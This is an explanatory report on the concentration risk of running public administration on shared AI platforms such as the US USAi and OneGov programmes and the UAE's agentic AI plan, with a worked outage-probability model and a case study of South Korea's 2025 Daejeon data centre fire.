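# Concentration risk when public administration runs on one AI platform

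## What a shared government AI platform is

A shared government AI platform is a common system through which several public agencies use AI models, tools and data connections. Without one, each agency that wants a chatbot has to buy it, review its security and connect it to its own files. Since 2025, some governments have started doing this work once for all their agencies. The United States runs a platform called USAi for its federal agencies and negotiates AI prices on their behalf through a single buyer. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) intends to move half of its government's services and operations to AI agents by the spring of 2028.

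Pooling of this sort can save money and effort. It also creates concentration risk, the risk of large simultaneous losses because many services depend on the same supplier, system or decision-maker. The size of that risk depends on what a government's agencies share, and they rarely share everything. Ministries that share a sign-in service but use different AI models, for example, face quite different risks from ministries that share only a model.

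### Agents, connectors and permission to run them

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, reading records and taking actions. Both rely on a language model, which only produces output, but an agent adds software that acts on that output. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to look up a case number, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the software reaches a set limit.

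A connector is a software link that lets an agent read from or write to an agency's system, such as a case file, a payment ledger or a mailbox. What an agent can do depends mostly on its connectors. Even a mediocre model can pay the wrong person if it has write access to the payment ledger, whereas any model without connectors can only produce text. Read and write access are separate permissions that someone has to grant. Someone also has to decide whether the agent acts under its own credential or that of the employee who started it.

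Before a US agency switches on a system of this kind, an official has to sign for it. An authorisation to operate is the formal decision by which a US agency accepts the security risk of running a system. "Accepts" is the important word. The official does not declare the system safe, but takes on, in the agency's name, whatever risk remains after the protections in the security plan. The paperwork can take months, so agencies have good reason to reuse one another's. In GSA's *Buy SI*, a purchasing guide from the General Services Administration, the federal government's central buyer and landlord, the advice is to build on an authority to operate that another agency has already granted. Cloud suppliers must also have, or be seeking, approval from FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for assessing the security of cloud services. (The "SI" in the title stands for "superintelligence", which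 President Trump ordered departments in September 2026 to write in place of "AI", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported. For the time being the new word has the old word's legal definition, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026).)

In a June privacy assessment, GSA (2026) explained that its own copy of USAi reuses, or "inherits", security controls from four systems underneath it: the core platform, GSA's cloud infrastructure, its security operations centre and its identity service. The official who authorises GSA's copy therefore relies on work that others did on those systems. On GSA's *Artificial intelligence* page, USAi carries the label "FISMA Moderate", after the federal information security law. This is the middle of three levels and covers systems whose failure would do serious,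 but not severe or catastrophic, harm.

The authorisation covers security, not whether a particular use of the system is sensible. At GSA, an AI Oversight Committee reviews new uses, and the Privacy Office oversees the privacy documents.

### One request, seven layers

A platform has seven layers: purchasing, hosting, identity, data, model, agent software and interface. A government can concentrate any one of them without concentrating the others. The layers are easiest to see by following a single request. Suppose a GSA employee wants a summary of a supplier's long complaint letter and a draft reply. GSA's committee has approved both uses.

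Purchasing happened well before the employee typed anything. GSA's IT department manages the contracts with the model companies, so the employee's office never deals with those companies. The hosting layer consists of machines in commercial data centres with FedRAMP authorisation. The identity layer is GSA's sign-in service, which checks who the employee is, asks for a second proof besides the password, and gives USAi the name, email address and other account details it relies on.

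The request contains the data the employee enters, which are the question, the letter and any personal details in the letter. GSA does not direct the models to collect more data. It keeps the raw exchange for 30 days and a redacted version for analytics.

The text then goes to a model. It is unclear from GSA's documents whether the company that made the model can see the letter. In its *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, GSA promised users that model vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. In the June 2026 assessment, GSA lists "AI Service Providers" among those who receive prompt and response content, under contracts that forbid them to train on government data. Both statements could be true if the recipients are the cloud companies that run the models and not the companies that built them. But Google does both, and elsewhere in the same assessment GSA refers to "AI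 Model Providers". The ambiguity matters here mainly because it shows how easily two layers of the platform can be confused when one company supplies both.

This request barely uses agent software. In the trial version, the chat tool could generate a web search if the user had that function turned on, which was about the closest it came to taking action. The last layer, the interface, is the chat window where the answer appears. GSA tells employees to check such answers before using them in official business, so a person reads the draft, corrects it and sends it.

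Instead of requesting a summary, the employee might ask the system to check whether the government paid this supplier late and, if so, to add the interest to the next payment. For this, the agent software needs a connector to the payment system, a credential, and permission to write. If another department keeps the payment records, it also needs cross-departmental access, which is permission for one agent, or one set of linked agents, to read or change records that more than one department holds. The host, the model and the chat window may stay the same. The changes are in the data and agent layers, so a manager who knew only which model the office was using would not notice them.

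USAi does allow automated work of this sort through its API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send text to the models with no person typing. The API lets an agency's system call the model, whereas a connector lets an agent access the agency's system. Someone who builds an agent will usually need both. GSA gives the data platform Databricks as an example of a system that might use the API. Anyone who links a system to USAi this way must get the use approved and update the privacy documents of the systems that supply or receive the data.

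### The American programmes

OneGov concentrates purchasing and very little else. GSA negotiates with software companies on behalf of the whole government, and each agency then places its own orders, mostly through resellers. In late November 2026 the programme listed five AI companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI), with promotional prices that end between February 2027 and January 2029. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest offer has no minimum purchase. State, local, territorial and tribal governments can also buy from Anthropic and OpenAI through OneGov. A department that buys Claude and one that buys ChatGPT share only a negotiator and a price list, and OneGov does not give them a common sign-in or a common store of records.

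GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free "evaluation suite" where agencies could try several companies' models before deciding what to buy. GSA had learned from early prototypes that employees wanted a conversational tool and a way to build AI into their workflows, and that managers wanted to see who was using what. USAi therefore has a chat tool, an API and a management console, and it offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to GSA's *Accelerating trusted AI adoption across government*. Agencies can use the console to control which employees use which models and to compare the models on standard tests. FedTech (2025) described the API as intended for operational and automated uses, such as large-scale data processing, and not for people typing prompts.

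Federal agencies have had to pay for USAi since September 2026. Will (2026) reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA updated its website to list a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". GSA gave no figures, and in October it was still promising on its *Partnerships* page to announce its rates soon.

GSA's expectations for the platform seem to have shifted along with its price. In May 2026 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told MeriTalk (2026) that USAi was not meant to be an "end-all, be-all" and gave agencies a baseline level of access. By October, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, was calling it "a shared government platform and landing zone" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). Palmer said that GSA does the "boring" work of acquisition and testing, saves each agency a months-long authorisation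 process, and is now moving from small pilots to operational use.

USAi is also the clearest case of a system that concentrates access in one platform but offers a choice of models. GSA's *Experience the best of American AI innovation* describes a single interface and a single agreement that replace separate contracts and security reviews for each vendor. The platform includes several competing models, and a user can put the same question to more than one of them. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told FedScoop that GSA wanted a "model garden" because the models have different strengths and weaknesses.

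Agencies that bought AI separately did not always have more models to choose from. Whitman told MeriTalk that many agencies have only one or two of the very large cloud companies available to them, which limits the models they can reach. For such an agency, joining USAi concentrates the purchasing and the interface but widens the choice of model. Twenty agencies could just as easily look decentralised on an organisation chart, each with its own contract, chat window and rented cloud, while all calling the same model.

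USAi is for civil servants, while America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, is for the public. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). The order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and the services of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. For now the site is a chatbot that answers questions and directs people to the right office. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (Bao, *特朗普推出AI政府门户America.gov，签署行政令要求各机构90天内整合接入*). From 2027, people should be able to submit documents and follow their cases there.

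Here the interface and identity layers are concentrated. People will sign in through Login.gov, GSA's account service for the public. In August the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, had already made Login.gov the "universal sign-on" for public services in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026). However, according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026), agencies have two years to offer Login.gov on a wide range of public websites and may keep commercial identity services alongside it.

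Bureaucracy Times pointed out that Trump's order treats records as a separate layer. It requires a shared identity service but disclaims any "centralized Federal system of records". On paper, the data stay with the agencies, much as they do in Estonia, where agencies query one another's databases over a common exchange. However, separate American orders push agencies to consolidate data.

### The Emirati plan

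The UAE began with a target, announced by its Cabinet in April 2026, of moving 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The stated purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", which goes well beyond what any of the American programmes promises. The plan is based on a directive from the country's president. A deputy prime minister oversees it, a taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs drives it, and the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a policy of collecting data once for use across government bodies, and a guide that encourages those bodies to reuse common parts such as digital identity. The country already has a national identity service,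 UAE Pass.

In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The announcement groups them into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, but doesn't list individual services. Each ministry or federal body is to form a team under its own head and put in place a "new Agentic AI operating system", and 80,000 federal employees are to receive training. It is unclear whether that operating system is one piece of software for the whole government or more of a common way of working. The Cabinet named no model supplier or host in its announcements.

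The first four agents were introduced at a later national retreat for more than 400 ministers, officials and media figures. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes each one briefly, in more modest terms than the April announcement. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams and speeds up sourcing. The customer happiness agent quickly finds information for the staff who answer the public. The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. The tax auditing agent verifies data and reviews taxes, but it is unclear from the description whether it can issue a decision or only prepare one for an auditor. Based on these descriptions, the agents mostly assist employees, and the technical support agent is perhaps the most likely to make changes by itself.

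It is also unclear what would count as half, because the government has spoken at different times of sectors, services and operations. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the firm Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists or enables, particularly simple, high-volume ones, but that questions of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC thought the computing capacity was largely in place but expected the redesign of workflows and policies to take years.

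### Where each programme sits

At present, America.gov only answers questions, and USAi's chat tool does little more than that for civil servants. An agency can build an agent on the USAi API, but it has to supply the connectors and permissions itself. What AI bought through OneGov can do depends on which product an agency buys and what it connects the product to. Only the UAE has declared that the aim of its whole programme is for agents to take action.

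| Layer | OneGov | USAi | America.gov | UAE plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | One negotiator, separate orders | One agreement with GSA | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Hosting | Varies by product and agency | One GSA platform in authorised clouds | Not public | Local sovereign and public clouds available; host not named |
| Identity | No common sign-in | Agency sign-in service (in GSA's case, its own) | Login.gov | UAE Pass for the public |
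| Data | No common store | Each agency manages its own prompts and files | Records stay with agencies | Collect once, use across government |
| Model | Five vendors | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Gemini and Grok | Not named |
| Agent software | Varies by product | Agencies build their own on the API | None for transactions until 2027 | Common "operating system", details not public |
| Interface | Each vendor's own | One chat tool and one console | One public website | Not public |
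| Chat or action | Depends on product and connections | Chat, plus an API for automated work | Chat | First four agents mostly assist staff; autonomous action is the goal |

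## Concentration risk and the case for pooling

Sharing a layer becomes a concentration risk only when many services depend on it. *Not every concentration is a risk* (Kocatepe, 2025), written for Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, gives the example of a technology company that serves every financial firm in Europe. Regulators would have no reason to treat the company as critical if plenty of competitors could easily take over its work at any time. Customers become dependent when they cannot do the work themselves and would struggle to move it elsewhere. EU rules on financial firms' technology suppliers include "a degree of dependency" in the legal definition of concentration risk (text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

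The harm from an outage also depends on which service stops. The Financial Stability Board's *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023), a toolkit for banks and their regulators, calls a service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. If twenty ministries lose a drafting tool for an afternoon, staff can write the letters themselves, but if the ministries lose the AI agents that pay pensions after the clerks who did that work have left, pensioners don't get their money.

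Concentration risk depends on how many services fail together, which is a separate problem from how often a system fails. In October 2024 the health service in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire had a major network incident every week, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). That is a very poor record, but a local network can fail every week without affecting a hospital in the next county. A national platform that fails only once in five years might disrupt every hospital at the same time.

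Market concentration is different from a government's dependence on one supplier. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, written during the Biden administration, counted three dominant cloud companies and put Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 80 to 95%. A government could spread its services evenly over those three clouds, or buy everything from one firm in a market of fifty. Using several suppliers helps with both problems. Agencies usually contract with several cloud companies at once for security, and Eyre points out that this also denies any one company the advantages of lock-in.

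Centralised authority concerns who may decide, and it becomes a source of concentration risk when one order or mistake takes effect in many services at once. GSA negotiates AI prices for the whole US government, but the departments' chatbots would keep running if its negotiators stopped work for a week. Services can also fail together without a common authority over them. FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) describes how an outage of Microsoft's email and collaboration services on 12 November 2026 hit the US House of Representatives, Australia's spy agency, London's Metropolitan Police and the State of Michigan, which no single body governs.

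### The case for pooling

Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, argued for pooling on price, asking "would you rather 50 different agencies negotiate" for similar services or have one do it for everybody. Heather Stier of GSA added that fragmentation "drives up costs, slows modernization, and makes it hard to manage risks". FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reports both remarks, along with GSA's estimate that agencies can save 70 to 90% on tools they already use. Britain has the problem Newbold described, with 209 NHS hospital and other secondary care bodies each buying their own infrastructure and more than 320 local councils negotiating their own agreements.

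The savings so far are real but may not last. GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement* that OneGov has saved $1.6 billion, about $1.4 billion of it from limited-time AI offers. Some suppliers have agreed to extend their offers. Smeltzer thought the total might be too low, because some agencies may have used OneGov prices as leverage in their own negotiations. Even if the savings last, the price argument supports pooling only the purchasing layer.

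The argument from security reviews goes further, because it requires agencies to share the reviewed system. Bracken reported that GSA's Ryan Palmer told an audience that agencies had been "solving the same problems over and over and over again" in separate pilots, and that government took decades to adopt the cloud in this way. One thorough review could well be better than twenty hurried ones. But a single review leaves every agency exposed to whatever the reviewers missed, and it can't cover everything, because each agency connects the platform to different records for different work. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, made a similar complaint about contracts, telling FedScoop that departments need different things from the same product and that a general statement of work does not commit the supplier to any of them.

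Expertise is perhaps the best reason to pool. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security roles in British central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Temporary staff made up 70% of the specialist security architects in post. A typical central government cyber specialist earns 35% less than a private-sector counterpart, so twenty departments cannot simply hire twenty good teams, though they might manage to hire one or two between them. But a central team also has to recruit, and Britain's new government cyber directorate started work in 2022 with about 32% of its posts empty. The National Audit Office found that it then made limited progress in helping departments to build skills.

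Central operators can also update everything at once. More than 75% of US civilian agencies missed a deadline set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to secure their cloud software, according to an inspector general's report covered by Starks (2026) in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*. CISA can issue such orders but has no power to enforce them. The operator of a shared platform could change the setting itself, although a faulty update would reach every agency just as quickly. The British review asserts that central intervention has "dramatically" improved public-sector cyber security in Canada, the United States and Australia, but the inspector general's findings suggest that this overstates the improvement in the United States.

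Finally, a large supplier may have fewer outages. The Financial Stability Board accepts that a bank may reasonably judge a market leader less risky than doing the work in-house or dividing it among several suppliers. Kocatepe expects serious failures at the largest providers to be exceptionally rare, partly because these companies have reputations to protect. Using several suppliers also adds costs, because the customer has to monitor and integrate each one. For a small firm, these costs can cancel out the entire saving from outsourcing.

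### What auditors found in separate systems

Advocates of pooling can point to audits of the systems that agencies run separately. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The GAO asked 24 agencies for their three systems most in need of replacement, received 69, and selected the worst 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems that the GAO had singled out in 2019.

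British auditors found much the same. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and rated 63 of them red, meaning that serious problems were likely and would be damaging. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. Independent reviewers also assessed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps in basic controls, such as tracking equipment and monitoring it for intruders. The National Audit Office said the variety of systems was one reason the government struggled to judge its overall resilience. Some departments were reluctant to tell the rest of government about their cyber incidents, so others often couldn't learn from them.

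The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has documented duplicate systems across government. A 2021 review found 190 authorisation services and 44 kinds of account, and NHS England alone uses around 50 platforms to manage contacts with the people it serves. Each extra system gives attackers another way in. Maintaining legacy technology also often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern equivalent. The department's best-known figure, a possible £45 billion a year in savings and productivity from full digitisation, is less reliable. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists it under "hype".

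These audits found serious problems, but they don't quite show that separation caused them. The American systems are in trouble mainly because they are old, and a central system can age too. Money was a large part of the British problem, as some departments cut their security programmes to pay for other things. More importantly, a shared AI platform replaces very little of the existing systems. An agent that checks a tax record still has to read it through a connector from the 59-year-old Treasury system, and it can do nothing if that system is down. Pooling the AI layers can only prevent failures that separate AI layers would have had.

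### Separate agencies on the same hosts

Separate systems often fail together, although those who prefer them usually assume otherwise. Every respondent to the British government's survey used one of two leading cloud providers, and many had accepted the default settings, including the default location. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded that an outage in one region could spread across public services. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that 95% of public bodies spent money with the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, or 99% of more than 1,100 bodies if one includes software that runs on those clouds. The figures come from Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, which also surveyed the email records of 19 departments and 10 councils and found extensive ties to American suppliers. These percentages are an upper limit on dependence,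 because a public body can spend money with a cloud company without needing it to function.

Agencies that choose their data centre locations carefully may still share one without knowing it. On 20 October 2025 a fault at an Amazon data centre region in Virginia disrupted HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax office, although Amazon has had a British region since 2016. Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office* quotes Brent Ellis of the research firm Forrester, who suspected that some part of HMRC's set-up depended on Virginia. The dependency could have been in HMRC's own design or in a component inside software it had bought. Twenty agencies with separate contracts could therefore have far fewer than twenty independent systems. They could also share errors if they all use the same model.

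### Twenty agencies and one platform

Suppose that twenty agencies each run their own system, and that each system has a 2% chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others. Now suppose that all twenty share one platform with a 0.5% chance of being down. For any single agency the shared platform is clearly better, because it would be down about two days a year instead of seven.

The expected number of agencies down on a given day is the number of agencies multiplied by the chance that each is down. For separate systems this is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and for the platform it is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. If harm is proportional to the number of agencies down, pooling cuts the expected harm by three-quarters.

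But the two arrangements differ greatly in how many agencies are down at once. With separate systems, no agency is down on two days out of three, exactly one is down on 27% of days, and three or more are down on only 0.7%. All twenty would practically never fail together. With the platform, all twenty are down together on 0.5% of days, or about one day in 200, and none are down on the rest.

Now suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of agencies down, so that one agency down does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and twenty do 400. This square equals the number of agencies down plus twice the number of pairs down. (Twenty agencies make 190 pairs, and 20 + 2 × 190 = 400.) With separate systems, the expected number of agencies down is 0.4, as before. Any given pair is down together with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the expected number of pairs down is 190 × 0.0004 = 0.076. The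 expected harm is therefore 0.4 + 2 × 0.076 = 0.552 units.

The platform's expected harm is 0.005 × 400 = 2.0, more than three times the 0.552 for separate systems, even though the platform is down a quarter as often as each of them. To break even, it would need an outage chance of 0.552 ÷ 400, or 0.138%, which is about one day in two years. A separate system's outage chance is 2%, which is 14.5 times as high, so the platform has to be about 14 times as reliable as the systems it replaces.

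### Whether the assumptions hold

The square is a strong assumption. It implies that all 190 pairs matter, and that when two agencies fail together, the overlap alone does as much harm as two further failures. This is plausible for a tax office and a benefits office, because a family waiting for one payment may be relying on the other. It is hard to believe for passports and fishing licences. If only some pairs interact this strongly and the harm from the rest simply adds up, the two arrangements tie at about 33 interacting pairs. On these numbers, a government with more such pairs should prefer separate systems, and one with fewer should pool.

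Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. Someone moving home in Britain has to contact 10 organisations. If they needed all ten on the same day, one failure would stop them finishing that day just as ten would. If each organisation had a separate system that was down on 2% of days, at least one would be down on 18% of days, compared with 0.5% for a shared platform. This exaggerates the benefit of pooling, because most people can spread the job over a fortnight. An agent that must read all ten departments' records to finish one task cannot spread the work out so easily.

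| How harm grows with the number of agencies down | Twenty separate systems | One platform at 0.5% | Platform outage chance at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2% |
| With the square | 0.552 | 2.0 | 0.138% |
| Not at all after the first failure | 0.332 | 0.005 | 33.2% |

There is little evidence on which row is closest to the truth. The Microsoft outage lasted more than twelve hours and also affected courts, hospitals and universities, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Yet FedScoop lists only mild harms to the public: late replies from Michigan and some crime reports that Londoners could not file online. Those services had lost email but could still make payments. A 2024 cyber attack on one pathology supplier did much more harm, forcing two London hospital trusts to postpone 10,152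 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. There is no comparison with the same trusts losing their laboratories at different times, so nobody can tell how steeply the harm rose.

Substitution helps explain why the harm might rise steeply. If one office's website is down, people phone, visit or wait, so a lone failure does little harm. In a joint failure, the substitute may also be down or overloaded. NHS England had 123 outages in 2024, and staff often fell back on paper. During the Microsoft outage, some organisations went back to fax machines. But HMRC missed 100,000 phone calls during an IT outage in December 2022, so the telephone is not always a reliable fallback. Paper will also work less well if agents do the job for several years and staff forget how.

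Independence is the assumption most favourable to separate systems, and a small amount of shared downtime can remove their advantage. Suppose a fifth of each agency's downtime, 0.4 percentage points out of the 2, comes from a common cloud host whose failure stops all twenty at once. Even with squared harm, the expected harm from the separate systems is then about 2.0, the same as for the platform.

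However, the platform needs a host as well. If it uses the same one, its 0.5% has to include the host's 0.4%, leaving only 0.1% for its own faults. If the 0.5% covers only the platform's own faults, the host raises the total to about 0.9% and the expected harm to about 3.6, which makes separate systems the better option again. Advocates of pooling can fairly say that many agencies already share a host, but they then have to count that host's failures against the platform too.

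### What a government would have to measure

A government would first need a common log of outages to replace the invented numbers with real ones. The log would record when each outage started and ended, what caused it, and the layer where it began. Britain doesn't have one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found no consistent measure of reliability across the public sector and no central record of the size and effect of incidents. A few years of such a log would provide a measured figure for each agency to replace the 2%, and would show how often agencies went down on the same day.

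The log would miss shared causes that have not failed yet. To find these, a government needs a map of what each service relies on, down to the hosting region, the sign-in service and the suppliers of its suppliers. It also needs to know which pairs of services make each other's failures worse. It could compare payment records, call volumes and complaints from days when one agency was down with those from days when several were. It needs to test fallbacks at full load, because a phone line that can handle one agency's callers may fail when twenty agencies' callers use it. Estimates of savings should use the prices that apply after promotional offers end. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that Britain's data on digital spending were too poor for informed decisions.

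The platform's own outage rate is the hardest number to estimate, because a good platform seldom fails. It would take nearly six years without an outage to show, with 95% confidence, that the daily chance of one is below the 0.138% break-even point. USAi has existed for about sixteen months, and even a perfect record over that time would rule out only rates above roughly 0.6%. Governments are choosing platforms well before such evidence can exist, so they will have to rely on the underlying components' record and on deliberate tests, in which someone switches off a shared part and sees which services stop.

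## Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops every service that depends on it because nothing can replace it in time. Switching off a shared component shows whether it is one. The time available depends on the service. An ambulance dispatcher needs a replacement within minutes, while a statistics office can wait for weeks.

Officials can do a rough test for single points of failure on paper. They pick a component, suppose it is gone, and work out which services would stop, for how long, and whether staff could do the work by hand. The component is a single point of failure if a vital service would stop for longer than people can wait and staff have no other way to provide it. The test works for a building, a sign-in service, an AI model or a supplier.

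A component can fail in several ways, and protection against one may not protect against the others. In a loss of service, the system stops but the records survive, and a standby system elsewhere can take over. In a loss of data, no copy of the records survives, so even a working system can't retrieve them. Standby systems and spare copies don't prevent a compromise, in which an intruder controls the component, which usually keeps running and may appear normal.

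### The Daejeon fire

South Korea lost both services and data in one night in September 2025. After a 2022 fire at a private data centre knocked out KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app, the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs the country's government data centres, recognised that the lithium batteries in its own computer rooms were a fire risk. It hired contractors to move the batteries at its main centre, in Daejeon, to the basement. During that work, on the evening of 26 September, a battery in a fifth-floor computer room caught fire.

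The contractors had illegally passed the job to two firms that were not registered for electrical work, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which covers the findings of the state auditors, the Board of Audit and Inspection. *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (김, 2026) reports that workers had switched off only one of the eight battery racks. The day after the fire, Asia Business Daily had quoted a vice minister as saying that the battery's power was already off. NIRS staff did not cut the power to the room, although their manual required it, and asked firefighters to hold back on water for fear of damaging the network. Firefighters began spraying water about three hours after the fire started.

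The fire destroyed 96 systems, all in one room, but every system in the building stopped because operators shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. Operators could not restart those 551 until engineers had repaired the cooling and turned the network and security equipment back on.

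The first official count of systems affected by the NIRS fire was 647. The government corrected it to 709 on 9 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. NIRS kept its full list of systems in management software that had also gone down.

Government24, the main website for public services, and mobile identity cards stopped working just before the Chuseok holiday. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* also lists disruption to postal deliveries, public procurement and the website families use to book cremations. After nearly a week, only 17% of the systems were running again. By 31 October, 89% were running, including all 40 in the top priority grade, and the last came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. A study for the auditors put the total damage at 351.1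 billion won (roughly $260 million), most of it from lost files and the time officials and citizens lost.

Very few systems could run anywhere else. According to a member of parliament cited in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), only 28 of the 647 systems had server-level disaster recovery, meaning a second set of servers ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. The auditors later counted 54 of the 709 with a disaster recovery system, of which NIRS managed to use only seven. They also counted 237 systems, possibly including some of those 54, that kept their original data and their backup in the same computer room, where one fire could destroy both.

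The worst loss of data was G-Drive, a shared drive for civil servants' working files, which held 858 terabytes, had 125,000 users and burned completely. An official said in Asia Business Daily's *“We Will Accelerate Recovery”... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* that it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and, unlike other systems, had no backup. Shortly before the fire, the interior ministry had told employees to keep everything on G-Drive and nothing on their own computers, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. Nobody has recovered the drive. Officials believe that final reports survive in Onnara, a separate system for approving documents, but drafts and notes kept only on G-Drive are gone.

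The auditors found that the national fire agency's "big data" store also had no backup and was permanently lost. This contradicts the NIRS director's statement in October 2025 that the only significant loss was data from the day of the fire (Asia Business Daily, *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*).

NIRS had not set target times for restoring each grade of system, and it began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The grades were also misleading. Some systems with a large effect on people's lives had low grades because few people used them, according to 한 (2026), in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*. Running the removal test by counting users would repeat this mistake.

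The government has since regraded 15,033 public systems by their effect on the public. It has also set a recovery time for each grade (한, 2026, *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*), which is a practical way to decide what "in time" means. The methods in the table come from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

| Grade | Number of systems | Time allowed for recovery | Planned method |
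|---|---|---|---|
| A1, vital to the nation | 73 | Up to 1 hour | Two sites running at once |
| A2, essential to the public | 157 | 3 to 12 hours | A standby system at another site |
| A3, important to administration | 671 | 1 to 5 days | A live copy of the data, with servers started later |
| A4, general | 14,132 | Up to 3 weeks | Backup copies at another site |

### Reporting diseases by phone and web form

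Some services continued while their online systems were down. When the fire stopped foreign visitors from entering their Korean address online, immigration officers entered it for them at the border, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). People who couldn't get immigration certificates online could collect them free from a local office.

South Korean doctors must report cases of infectious disease to local health centres, and the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency's information system carries those reports to the people who look for outbreaks. The system was down from 26 September to 28 October. For the most urgent diseases, such as avian influenza and Middle East respiratory syndrome, the agency told people to call its existing 24-hour hotline. There were too many reports of less urgent diseases, such as measles and hepatitis,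 to handle by phone and fax alone, so within a day staff built an online form with Naver Forms, a commercial service that did not depend on the Daejeon centre. Doctors phoned or faxed their local health centre, whose staff entered a few essential facts in the form. Hospitals and clinics that track common illnesses such as influenza uploaded weekly spreadsheets through Google Forms.

Once the system was back, health centres entered the official reports from the outage, and the agency compared the two sets of figures. The temporary forms had captured 3,913 cases and the restored system showed 4,098, so the forms had missed about 5%. They missed a larger share of some diseases, including 13% of hepatitis C cases, probably because laboratories confirmed some of those later. The agency also found a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals for each disease, but that figure mostly reflects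 a few common diseases, and chickenpox alone made up 43% of cases. The agency had no measure of whether its response to outbreaks was slower during the outage.

Even so, this was a good result, and the small volume of work helps explain it. The forms covered about 120 cases a day across roughly 260 health centres, or about one every two days per centre. Staff already knew which facts mattered, and doctors still had telephones. A tax office with a million returns to process could not have used the same method. The government has now put the disease system in grade A1, so it should be restored within an hour if it fails again.

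### Whether centralisation was at fault

Defenders of central data centres can reply that Korea's mistake was leaving out the backups, not putting 709 systems in one building. This is a strong argument. After its own disaster in 2022, Kakao announced plans to link three data centres so that it could survive the loss of one. If NIRS had had a working second site, most people might hardly have noticed the fire. Systems elsewhere were not obviously safer either. The National AI Strategy Committee found that, in June 2025, 69.5% of the facilities running the two most important grades of public system had no separate battery room.

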